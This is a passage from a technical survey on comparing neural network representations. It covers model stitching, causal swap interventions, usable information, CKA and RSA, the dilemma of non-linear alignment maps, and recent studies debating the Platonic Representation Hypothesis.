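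Researchers can still swap recorded brain activity into an artificial network, even if they can't swap anything back. Grant cites a 2022 study by Sexton and Love that fed transformed brain recordings into a trained vision model. As with stitching, a successful transfer doesn't show that the brain itself uses the information.

Grant proposes a substitute for the brain's response in the missing direction. Suppose a swap should leave the recorded system with a count of two while it is still seeing items. The recordings already include moments when the system had just seen a second item, so the researcher can train the rotation with a penalty for differences between the altered state and those recordings. This doesn't require putting the altered state into the system and observing its behaviour. Grant, Han and colleagues later reused the penalty to discourage unnatural states.

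Grant tested this with two artificial counting networks, treating one as if its states could be recorded but not changed. Because they could in fact be changed, Grant later swapped states into that network to check the results. The new method transferred information into it better than ordinary stitching or a direct fit between the two networks' activations. For transfers into the other network, the method did as well as a search with full access to both.

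This final check would be missing with a real brain. The rotation might produce states that look like natural recordings but differ in ways that matter to the brain, and Grant acknowledges that confirming the match would still require something like optogenetic stimulation. The method could reduce the number of stimulation experiments, because training would use recordings and only the final test would use interventions.

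## Does alignment under one definition imply alignment under another?

On the colour task, stitching and swapping both succeed between any two of the five example networks, yet CKA between them is as low as 0.71. Successful stitching and swapping on a single task therefore don't imply similar geometry. Other implications hold under certain conditions and are easier to state with a common unit of measurement.

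### Usable information

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* takes information as that unit. Information is a reduction in uncertainty, and the paper counts only what a particular kind of reader can extract. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear classifiers. The reader's remaining uncertainty about a target $Y$, after seeing a representation $Z$, is the lowest average loss that any of these predictors can reach:

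$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[Z](Y)\big].$$

Usable information is the amount by which seeing $Z$ lowers the loss. If $H_0$ is the lowest loss that the reader can reach without seeing $Z$, then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_0 - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z).$$

Multiplying the two units of the hypothetical layer (c, cs) gives the shape s, so an unrestricted reader can extract one full bit of information about shape. A linear classifier can extract none, because neither unit correlates with shape and a weighted sum cannot multiply them. Both readers can extract the full bit from A's layer (c, s).

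Stitching fits into this scheme. Let $h_2$ be the end network's later layers, and let the reader apply them either to the end network's own representation $Z_2$ or to a mapped version of the front network's representation $Z_1$. The usable information that $Z_2$ adds to $Z_1$ is then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2 \to Y \mid Z_1) = \max\Big(0,\; \inf_{T} \mathcal{L}\big(h_2(T(Z_1))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(h_2(Z_2)\big)\Big),$$

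where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average cross-entropy loss and $T$ ranges over the permitted stitching maps. This is Bansal and colleagues' stitching penalty with negative values set to zero. For example, if A has an output for shape and receives D's representation, the best it can do is give each shape a probability of one half. Its loss rises from zero to one bit, which is exactly the information about shape that D lacks.

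### From the same information to the same tasks

Two representations have the same information about the input if someone who knows either one can learn nothing more about the input from the other. Ordinary networks always respond to an input in the same way, so two of them meet this condition when any inputs with identical representations in either network also have identical representations in the other. A, B and C have the same information because each gives the four pictures four different representations. D and E have the same information as each other, but less than A.

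Suppose that $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ have the same information, and take any task whose correct answer depends only on the input. The two representations are then equally informative for that task:

1. Knowing $Z_1$ gives each possible input a probability.
2. Learning $Z_2$ as well leaves these probabilities unchanged, because it reveals nothing more about the input.
3. The probability of each answer is the sum of the probabilities of the inputs with that answer, so it doesn't change either. $Z_2$ therefore adds nothing about the task.
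4. The same argument works with $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ exchanged.

The converse is false because a task may need only part of the information about the input. For example, A and D are equally informative about colour, although D has lost the information about shape. Agreement on a task guarantees the same information about the input only if the task is to identify the input itself.

A similar argument applies to detailed and coarse tasks. If two representations are equally informative about 100 classes of photograph, they are equally informative about 20 broader groups of those classes. The paper tested this with stitching on CIFAR-100, which has such groups, and found that functional similarity was almost always at least as high for the broad groups as for the 100 classes.

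The paper also claims that perfect stitching in both directions proves that two representations contain the same information about a task. This is true if both networks do the task without error, but not in general. Suppose the task is to name both colour and shape. D stores only the colour, as (c, 0), and another network stores only the shape, as (0, s). The later layers of both read colour from the first coordinate and shape from the second, and guess when a coordinate is 0. Each network has a loss of one bit, which doesn't change if it receives the other's representation unaltered. Stitching is therefore perfect in both directions, although the representations have no information in common.

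### Why a high CKA is not enough

The paper calls two representations "representationally similar" when they have the same information, but such pairs can have a lower CKA than pairs with different information. A and C have the same information and a CKA of 0.78, while C and D have different information and a CKA of 0.99. Raising the CKA threshold for similarity doesn't fix this. If C stretched colour by a factor of $t$ instead of 3, its CKA with D would be $t^2/\sqrt{t^4+1}$, which is 0.99995 for $t = 10$, yet shape still could not be predicted from D better than chance.

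A CKA of exactly 1 means that the two tables of inner products are proportional, so one representation is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, apart from a possible shift. An affine map can therefore convert either into the other, and stitching will work for any task. This is guaranteed only for the inputs compared, since the networks may differ on others.

In practice, high representational similarity still tends to predict successful stitching. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, measuring how much of each representation's variance a map could reconstruct from the other. As the reconstructed share approached 100%, the probability that stitching kept more than 95% of the original accuracy also approached 100%. In fully connected networks, CKA closely tracked reconstruction by rotation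 and rescaling, with an $R^2$ of 0.937. The study didn't include Transformers or stitch fully connected networks to convolutional ones.

### A bound on stitching error

A different measure of geometric similarity gives a guarantee even when agreement is imperfect. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* considers the best linear prediction of the end network's representation from the front network's. Let $\tilde{A}$ be the mean squared error of that prediction. Feeding the prediction into the end network's later layers changes their input by $\sqrt{\tilde{A}}$ in the root-mean-square sense. If those layers never magnify a difference by more than a factor of $\kappa$, their output changes by at most $\kappa\sqrt{\tilde{A}}$. Adding the end network's own error gives

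$$\sqrt{\mathcal{R}_{\text{stitch}}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathcal{R}_2} + \kappa\sqrt{\tilde{A}},$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{stitch}}$ and $\mathcal{R}_2$ are the mean squared errors of the stitched network and the end network.

A linear map predicts D from A perfectly, so $\tilde{A}$ is 0 and stitching from A to D adds no error. In the other direction, a linear map fails to predict the shape, and $\tilde{A}$ is 1. If A's later layers output the value of s, then $\kappa$ is 1, and both the error bound and the stitched network's actual error are 1. If they output c instead, the bound is still 1 but the actual error is 0. A small $\tilde{A}$ therefore guarantees a good stitch, but a good stitch is still possible when $\tilde{A}$ is large.

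The guarantee is weak when $\kappa$ is large, and it disappears for a network that makes hard decisions, because a rule that uses only the sign of a number can change its answer when that number changes slightly. The theorem also assumes squared error, although most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy.

The paper presents the theorem as a link between stitching and kernel alignment, but $\tilde{A}$ is the error left by a regression, not 1 − CKA. Predicting A from D and predicting C from D both leave an error of 1, although the CKA scores are 0.71 and 0.99.

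The paper shows that when only a linear layer of the end network remains, the stitched network's error equals that of the best linear readout from the front network. Stitching at the last layer therefore doesn't compare the two networks' representations, because the end network's representation has no effect on the error.

### The same function with different geometry

A network's representational geometry can change while its function stays the same. A two-layer linear network computes $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, and its hidden representation is $W_1 x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, changes the hidden representation but not the output. The hidden layer can also carry information irrelevant to the task, as long as the later weights cancel it.

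Braun and colleagues derived every combination of weights that solves a given task and found that the hidden representations can have almost any geometry. In one example, a network correctly placed items in a hierarchy while its hidden representations of them formed the shape of an elephant. They also altered a non-linear network that recognised handwritten digits until its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any image in the training set.

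Braun and colleagues asked what could force the geometry of a network's hidden representations to reflect the task. In linear networks, neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise does. The damage from input noise depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, and different pairs of $W_1$ and $W_2$, with different hidden geometries, can give the same product.

Resistance to noise in the weights does constrain the geometry. The hidden activations multiply any noise in $W_2$, and $W_2$ multiplies any noise in $W_1$. With suitably scaled noise, the expected damage grows with

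$$\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2,$$

where $X$ holds all the inputs. For linear versions of the example networks that output c, this sum is 5 for D, 9 for A and 40.1 for C. Weight noise therefore favours D, which has dropped the irrelevant shape. Any two networks that minimise the sum for the same task and inputs have identical tables of inner products, so RSA and CKA would correctly report perfect similarity.

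Keeping all the weights small also determines the geometry of the representations, but it generally produces a different geometry from keeping the activations and the later weights small. Two networks that compute the same function could therefore have a low similarity score only because their training favoured keeping different quantities small.

Conversely, identical geometry does not guarantee the same behaviour or the same causal role, and showing this needs no special construction. If one copy of A reports colour and another reports shape, their CKA is 1, but their answers, coded as +1 or −1, match for only half of the pictures. Swapping the first unit's value can change the colour network's answer but not the shape network's.

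### Identical and nearly identical outputs

Classifiers and language models give a probability for every possible label or next token, which reveals more about a representation than the final answer does. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models of the form

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big),$$

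where $f(x)$ is the final representation of the input, with $M$ dimensions, and $g(y)$ is a vector for label $y$. Dividing the probabilities of two labels and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)^\top\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big).$$

If two models give identical probabilities, these ratios are all the same for both. Each ratio gives a linear equation in the coordinates of $f(x)$, and $M$ independent equations determine $f(x)$. One model's final representation must therefore be an invertible linear transformation of the other's, so CCA would be 1, although CKA could be lower.

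This requires more labels than dimensions, and both the representations and the label vectors must span the whole space. GPT-2 meets the first requirement because it has about 50,000 possible tokens and far fewer dimensions. The colour task doesn't, because its two labels provide only one equation for a layer of two units. The colour probabilities therefore can't determine what the layer does with shape.

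Nearly identical probabilities give no such guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues constructed a model in which each class's representations cluster around that class's label vector, then made a second model with the clusters and label vectors in a different order. Lengthening the label vectors shrinks the probabilities of all the wrong labels towards zero in both models. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the models' outputs, which is 0 for identical probabilities, and the mean CCA between their representations.

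| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The order of the clusters affects only the ratios between the probabilities of labels that both models assign almost no probability, and KL divergence gives these ratios very little weight. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a stricter distance that compares log-probabilities across nearly all labels. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$. The bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, and the distances between the networks they trained on photographs were too large to meet this condition.

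Two of those networks still arranged the ten CIFAR-10 classes differently in their two-dimensional final layers. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean CCA was only 0.55. This is good evidence that equally accurate models can have different geometry. However, their outputs also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, and such a narrow layer may have forced arbitrary choices that a wider one would avoid.

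### How flexible may the alignment map be?

Relaxing the limits on the alignment map can make a false account of a network look correct. A's later layers read the colour directly from the first unit. Suppose somebody proposes instead that A names the colour by storing the shape s and the product m = cs, then multiplying the two.

With a simple non-linear map, this algorithm correctly predicts the effect of all 16 swaps, compared with only 10 for the best rotation. The map reverses the sign of the first coordinate whenever the picture is a circle, which turns (c, s) into (cs, s). Take a red circle as the base and a red square as the source. The map turns the base into (−1, −1) and the source into (1, 1). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, −1). Undoing the map gives (−1, −1), so A outputs blue. The algorithm also predicts blue, because m is now 1 and s is −1.

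Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
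- The network solves the task.

Because each input has its own state, the map can identify the input from the state. It puts the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input in one coordinate, and keeps the other information it needs in the spare ones. After a swap, the reverse map sends the new combination to a state that produces the predicted answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Since the map itself supplies the algorithm's values, the match gives no evidence about how the network solves the task.

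### What flexible maps found in untrained models

The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues first tested this on the equality task that Geiger and colleagues had used. With rotations, IIA fell at the third layer for the two algorithms that compare pairs, as it had before. With a more flexible map, a small invertible neural network, IIA was close to perfect at every layer. In networks with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%. For the algorithm that stores the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, probably because even the flexible one had too little capacity.

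They then tested Pythia language models on the task from Sun and Toneva's study, which is to name which of two people in a sentence receives something. The algorithm stores whether the two names appear in the same order both times. IIA reached 100% with randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models don't learn the task even after full training.

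These models break the theorem's last assumption, but researchers can easily detect them by using the same input as both base and source. An invertible map then changes nothing, so the model gives its usual answer, right or wrong. Tests on pairs of different inputs can miss these wrong answers, so researchers should report the model's ordinary accuracy alongside IIA.

The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA throughout training, even before that point. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. Because simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned the task, how simple a map can be may be a better indicator of what a model has learned than the highest IIA that any map can reach.

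The flexible maps worked on sentences they had not seen in training, but IIA was low when the names in those sentences were also new. The maps had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the algorithm's variable.

### The case for linear maps

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps can miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they can find almost any algorithm in the network. Earlier researchers faced the same problem with probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn the task itself, and they never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

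The main argument for linear maps is that most layers begin by taking weighted sums, so a network can use linearly encoded information in a single step. In the Pythia experiment, IIA also followed the model's accuracy more closely with rotations than with flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not justify it formally. Even with rotations, though, IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

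There is also good evidence that some encoding is not linear. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models arranged the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and in which recurrent networks stored sequences non-linearly. A rotation can still handle the circle by isolating the plane it lies in and swapping both dimensions together. The recurrent networks are a harder case because there may be no set of directions that contains only one stored item.

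Rotations are the better starting point because they are less able than more flexible maps to compute the answer themselves. This makes a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) more informative, although a low one doesn't show that the variable is absent. A researcher who moves to a more flexible map should also test it on an untrained copy of the network and on new kinds of input. Without those checks, even an IIA of 100% from a flexible map is very weak evidence.

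### Several algorithms can fit one network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two of the several ways to build this function from simpler logical operations.

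Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly. Without any rotation, the search found 159 ways to assign their variables to groups of units with an IIA of 100%. In further tests, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 3,700 in networks with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of perfect assignments, but only up to four functions.

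These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because they include cases where the same algorithm was found in different places. A network may simply keep a copy of a variable, as E does with colour. Two different algorithms also fitted the same network, which is more troubling. We don't know how often this happens in large models, because nobody can search them exhaustively.

Méloux and colleagues point out that having several valid explanations of a network may be acceptable if the goal is only to predict or control it. It matters more when comparing networks. If two networks both match one algorithm but also both match a rival, the shared match doesn't show that they work in the same way. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out.

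### Which implications hold

Successful swaps between two networks imply successful stitching. If we fix the base state in Grant's procedure, the state after the swap is an affine function of the source state, so the swap works as a stitching map. If swaps always make the receiving network give the source's answer, whatever the base, then with this map the receiving network gives the correct answer for every input that the source network gets right. Successful stitching doesn't imply successful swaps, as E's unused second unit showed.

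| If two networks have | Does it follow that they have | Conditions | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same information about the input | Equal information for every task based on it? | Yes, for a reader with no limits | A linear reader can get the shape from A but not from (c, cs) |
| Functional alignment on one task | The same information about the input? | Only if the task is to identify the input | A and D on colour |
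| A high CKA | Functional alignment on every task? | Only if CKA is exactly 1, and only for the inputs tested | C and D have a CKA of 0.99, but D lacks shape |
| A CKA of 1 | The same answers and responses to swaps? | Only if their later layers also correspond | Two copies of A, one reporting colour and one reporting shape |
| A small regression error | A small stitching error? | Yes, with squared error and later layers that don't magnify differences much | A hard decision can change after a tiny error |
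| Identical output probabilities | Linearly related final representations? | Yes, with enough labels and vectors that span the space | Nielsen and colleagues' reordered clusters, whose outputs are only nearly identical |
| Successful swaps of everything that determines the answer | Functional alignment on that task? | Yes, if the swaps work in both directions for every base and source | Swaps that work only for some bases |
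| A successful stitch | A front network that uses the information it passes on? | Not without an intervention on the front network | A stitch that reads E's unused second unit |
| Causal alignment on one task | Similar geometry? | Not in general | A and D on colour, with a CKA of 0.71 |
| A perfect match to the same algorithm | The same internal mechanism? | Not without limits on the map and tests of rival algorithms | A matches both direct colour reading and the roundabout algorithm |

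## Are independently trained models converging on one representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as AI models improve, they are coming to represent the world in the same way. In 2026 several groups re-examined the evidence, often with the same models and images, and reached different conclusions. Two networks can agree on which inputs are close together without agreeing on how far apart they are, and this difference matters in the dispute.

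### The Platonic hypothesis

Huh and colleagues hypothesise that networks trained on different kinds of data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data. A photograph and its caption, for example, are two records of the same scene. The Platonic representation hypothesis, as it is called, compares training data to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners never see the real objects that cast them.

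"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compares 78 vision models. Those that did well on many visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones differed more from one another. The paper then compares vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair, it measures the overlap between the image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with the vision models, and those with more overlap also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

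The highest overlap was 0.16, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two of ten neighbours on average. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

They suggest three reasons why better models might converge:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less choice.
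- If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach it.
- Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger ones.

These pressures are plausible, but none guarantees convergence. Umar and Laio found that networks that generalise better don't necessarily have more closely aligned representations. Braun and colleagues' elephant-shaped representations also show that good performance doesn't determine the geometry of a network's representations.

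Huh and colleagues also describe ideal conditions under which convergence would be exact. Contrastive learning, in their version, trains a network to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. The best representation $f$ then satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur close together, $P(x_a)$ and $P(x_b)$ are their separate probabilities, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose that each event in the world produces exactly one image and one caption, and that no two events share either. Two images then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so the logarithm is the same for both. The vision and language networks would have the same table of inner products apart from a constant, which centring removes, and their CKA would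 be 1.

Real captions don't meet this condition, because they leave out much of the scene and the same caption can fit many images. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that two models can converge only as far as their inputs share information. In their tests, more detailed captions raised the overlap.

### Shared neighbours without shared distances

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models and, like the original study, took the highest score over all pairs of layers. They then correlated the scores with the language models' capability, before and after calibrating the scores by shuffling. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap.

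Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. A version of CKA that gives weight mainly to nearby inputs showed no agreement after calibration. The models seemed to agree on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call their hypothesis a refinement of the Platonic one, because two models with identical distances must also have identical neighbours.

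### Overlap in larger collections

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions whether ten neighbours out of 1,024, about 1% of the collection, are local at all. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbours only because nothing closer is available. With millions of images, a vision model can match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car, so the models pick different neighbours even though both choices are reasonable.

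Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 image–caption pairs as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million pairs. The models then shared hardly any of their closest neighbours, though the overlap was still far above the chance level of less than 0.000001. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so size alone doesn't explain the fall. The overlap between vision and language was stable when the number of neighbours stayed at 1% of the collection.

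They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. If they are right, even the local agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' calibration is coarse.

A second experiment used ImageNet photographs with detailed captions. CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% as high as between vision models, but RSA was only 51–58% as high. Longer captions increased similarity up to about 100–250 words and then made little difference, so missing detail in the captions cannot explain the whole gap.

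The breakdown by class is weaker evidence than the collapse in large collections that vision and language models disagree mainly about details. Within classes, RSA between vision and language models was 77–85% of the level between vision models. For the arrangement of whole classes, it was 0.79, which is at most 84% of the level between vision models, since the least similar pair of vision models scored 0.94. Relative to the agreement between vision models, vision and language models therefore agreed about as well within classes as between them.

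Koepke and colleagues also found that neighbour overlap fell when they added several captions for each image, or several images for each caption, even though they counted any match to the right source as correct. A low overlap can therefore reflect an uneven number of images and captions as well as a difference between models.

### Do newer models still follow the trend?

Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia images. When they measured capability with four tests of knowledge and reasoning, models stronger than those in the 2024 study did not follow its trend line. The line predicted these models' overlap with DINOv2 less accurately than guessing their average overlap would have. The trend partly continued when capability was measured by text prediction or a common-sense test.

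The captions seem to account for part of this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., 2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model. On short, noisy Wikipedia captions, overlap correlated at 0.46 with accuracy on a general-knowledge test. On long descriptions written by people, the correlation was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Caption quality therefore seems to matter more than length. Overlap did not correlate significantly with mathematical ability, so it is not a general indicator of a language model's capability.

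With better captions, overlap between vision and language models rose above 0.3, while pairs within one modality reached about 0.5. Some separately trained pairs scored higher than CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. Separately trained models can't match images with captions without an added map, so neighbour overlap doesn't measure that ability. Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 images, so their results don't resolve the objection that this scale is coarse.

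### Relational structure at two scales

Comparing neighbour overlap with CKA mixes two differences. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores the sizes of distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences by adding a global measure that ignores the sizes of distances.

Their measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. A tree over n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of these that two models' trees share. Across the same 204 model pairs that Gröger and colleagues had compared, the score was always above chance after calibration and generally grew with model size. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

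You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight based on how well the two models agreed on its length:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_{ij} - \log d'_{ij}|}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $d_{ij}$ and $d'_{ij}$ are the two models' distances, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 for τ = 0.01. At these three settings, neighbour overlap fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and tree overlap fell to 83%, 35% and 6%.

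Some drop is inevitable because a stricter test lowers every score below perfect agreement. The advantage of larger models also shrank, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models are converging in relational structure, both locally and globally, but much less in their distances. They found the same pattern for video and text.

### Ordering the criteria by strength

Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that these studies disagree partly because they test different things. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second.

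For example, suppose one model places four inputs along a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and another places them at 0, 1, 10 and 100. The six distances have the same order, from shortest to longest, in both models. Each input therefore has the same nearest neighbours, the spanning trees match, and RSA with Spearman's correlation is 1. But the distances are not proportional, so CKA is 0.90 rather than 1. These models have converged by every criterion that uses only the order of distances, but not by CKA.

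The table runs from the strongest criterion to the weakest. Exact agreement on any row guarantees agreement on the rows below it.

| What the two models must agree on | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| All distances | The idealised learners of Huh and colleagues |
| All distances, apart from overall scale | A CKA of 1 |
| The order of all distances | An RSA of 1 with Spearman's correlation |
| The order of distances from each input | A neighbour overlap of 1 for every k |
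| The k nearest neighbours of each input | A neighbour overlap of 1 for one k |

If two models rank all distances between inputs in the same order, they also have identical spanning trees, but trees and neighbour sets do not determine each other. For example, inputs at 0, 1 and 3 have the same tree as inputs at 0, 2 and 3, but the middle input is nearest to the first input in one case and to the last in the other. Two models may also group four inputs into the same two close pairs but link the pairs through different members, which gives them the same nearest neighbours but different trees.

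This explains how the Platonic hypothesis can be much stronger than the evidence for it. In its idealised form, the hypothesis requires all distances to match, while the main evidence concerns neighbours. But the guarantees in the table hold only for exact agreement, and no pair of vision and language models comes close to that. When scores are imperfect, the order may not hold. For example, C and D have a CKA of 0.99 but an RSA of only 0.87.

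### How much of the collapse is an effect of scale?

Neighbour overlap falls when the second model moves other inputs across the boundary between a given input's k nearest neighbours and the rest. Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the expected number of replaced neighbours is close to the expected number of these crossings. In a larger collection the boundary is closer to the input, so a smaller difference between the models' distances is enough to move a neighbour across it.

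With the number of neighbours fixed at ten, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Each doubling of the collection lowered the overlap by about a third, compared with about 14% for pairs of vision models and less than 1% for copies of one language model trained from different seeds. Overlap due to chance would halve with each doubling. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, scores with 10 and 100 neighbours differed by at most 4%.

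These results agree with those of Koepke and colleagues, who explain the collapse in much the same way. The disagreement is about what the collapse implies. It is compatible with convergence on coarse structure, but it is evidence against convergence on a single representation, because two identical representations would overlap completely at every scale. The fall was also steepest between vision and language, which shows that the change of scale does not fully explain it.

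### What the spanning trees add

Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. If a tree connected an input only through longer links, replacing one of them with the link to its nearest neighbour would reduce the total length. Tree overlap therefore partly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap, which helps explain the correlation of 0.968.

Shi and colleagues compared 136 pairs of vision and language models and found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two models' spanning trees shared. These links also make up 84–85% of each tree, so the high figure mostly reflects how spanning trees are built.

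The remaining links, which connect separate groups of neighbours, provide the evidence of global agreement. Their overlap was above chance in 93% of pairs at the middle layers and in all pairs at the last layer. This overlap did not clearly grow with model size. In the BLOOMZ family of language models, the trend at the last layer was positive but not statistically significant. The trees therefore support some shared global structure, but they do not establish convergence.

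### Can calibration remove a real trend?

The Aristotelian hypothesis depends on the finding that calibration largely removes CKA's growth with capability. Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself could cause this. When n inputs are paired at random, the expected CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_{\text{eff}}\, D'_{\text{eff}}}}{n-1},$$

where $D_{\text{eff}}$ and $D'_{\text{eff}}$ are the two layers' effective dimensions. Chance CKA therefore varies from layer to layer, whereas chance neighbour overlap is the same for all of them.

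The highest shuffled score usually comes from layers with a high effective dimension, which may not be the layers with the highest real score. For example, suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.30 and its threshold from shuffling is 0.05. Its calibrated score is 0.25/0.95, or 0.26. A larger model has a best CKA of 0.36, but another of its layers raises the threshold to 0.20. Its calibrated score is 0.16/0.80, or 0.20, so calibration reverses the models' ranking.

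Shi and colleagues looked for this effect in four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA score across layers.

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

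The trend remained only in Pythia, where the real scores grew faster than the threshold. But when the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend stayed positive in all four families. Calibration also barely changed the trends for neighbour overlap and debiased CKA.

This is good evidence that the missing CKA trend does not necessarily mean a lack of global convergence. The calibration is still a valid test of whether a maximum exceeds chance, but the rescaled maximum is not a reliable measure of how much agreement there is.

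Two of Shi and colleagues' predictions about this effect failed. They expected calibration to weaken the trend in Pythia by at least 0.10, but it did not. They also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to stay positive if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it fell to −0.88. Calibrating after taking the maximum therefore can't be the only cause of the effect. The LLaMA-1 figures come from just three model sizes, too few for a statistically significant trend.

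The trend with model size can depend on a routine processing choice, even for neighbour overlap. The original study limited extreme activations before scaling each representation to length 1. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ models, after subtracting the chance level, this processing gave size trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Scaling without limiting extreme activations gave −1.00 and −0.92. These figures cover only one model family at one depth.

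### Predictions that failed in trained networks

Shi and colleagues also asked which criteria two separately trained networks should be expected to meet. They proved results for two simple models, then tested those results in networks that classify or compare small photographs.

One proof concerns a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one set of weighted sums and reconstructs it with another. As in the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, many hidden representations work equally well, and with ordinary gradient descent the starting weights largely determine which one the network learns. In experiments, none of 48 pairs of such networks met the researchers' standards for agreement in neighbours, distances or CKA, however much data they were trained on. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, pairs agreed reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples.

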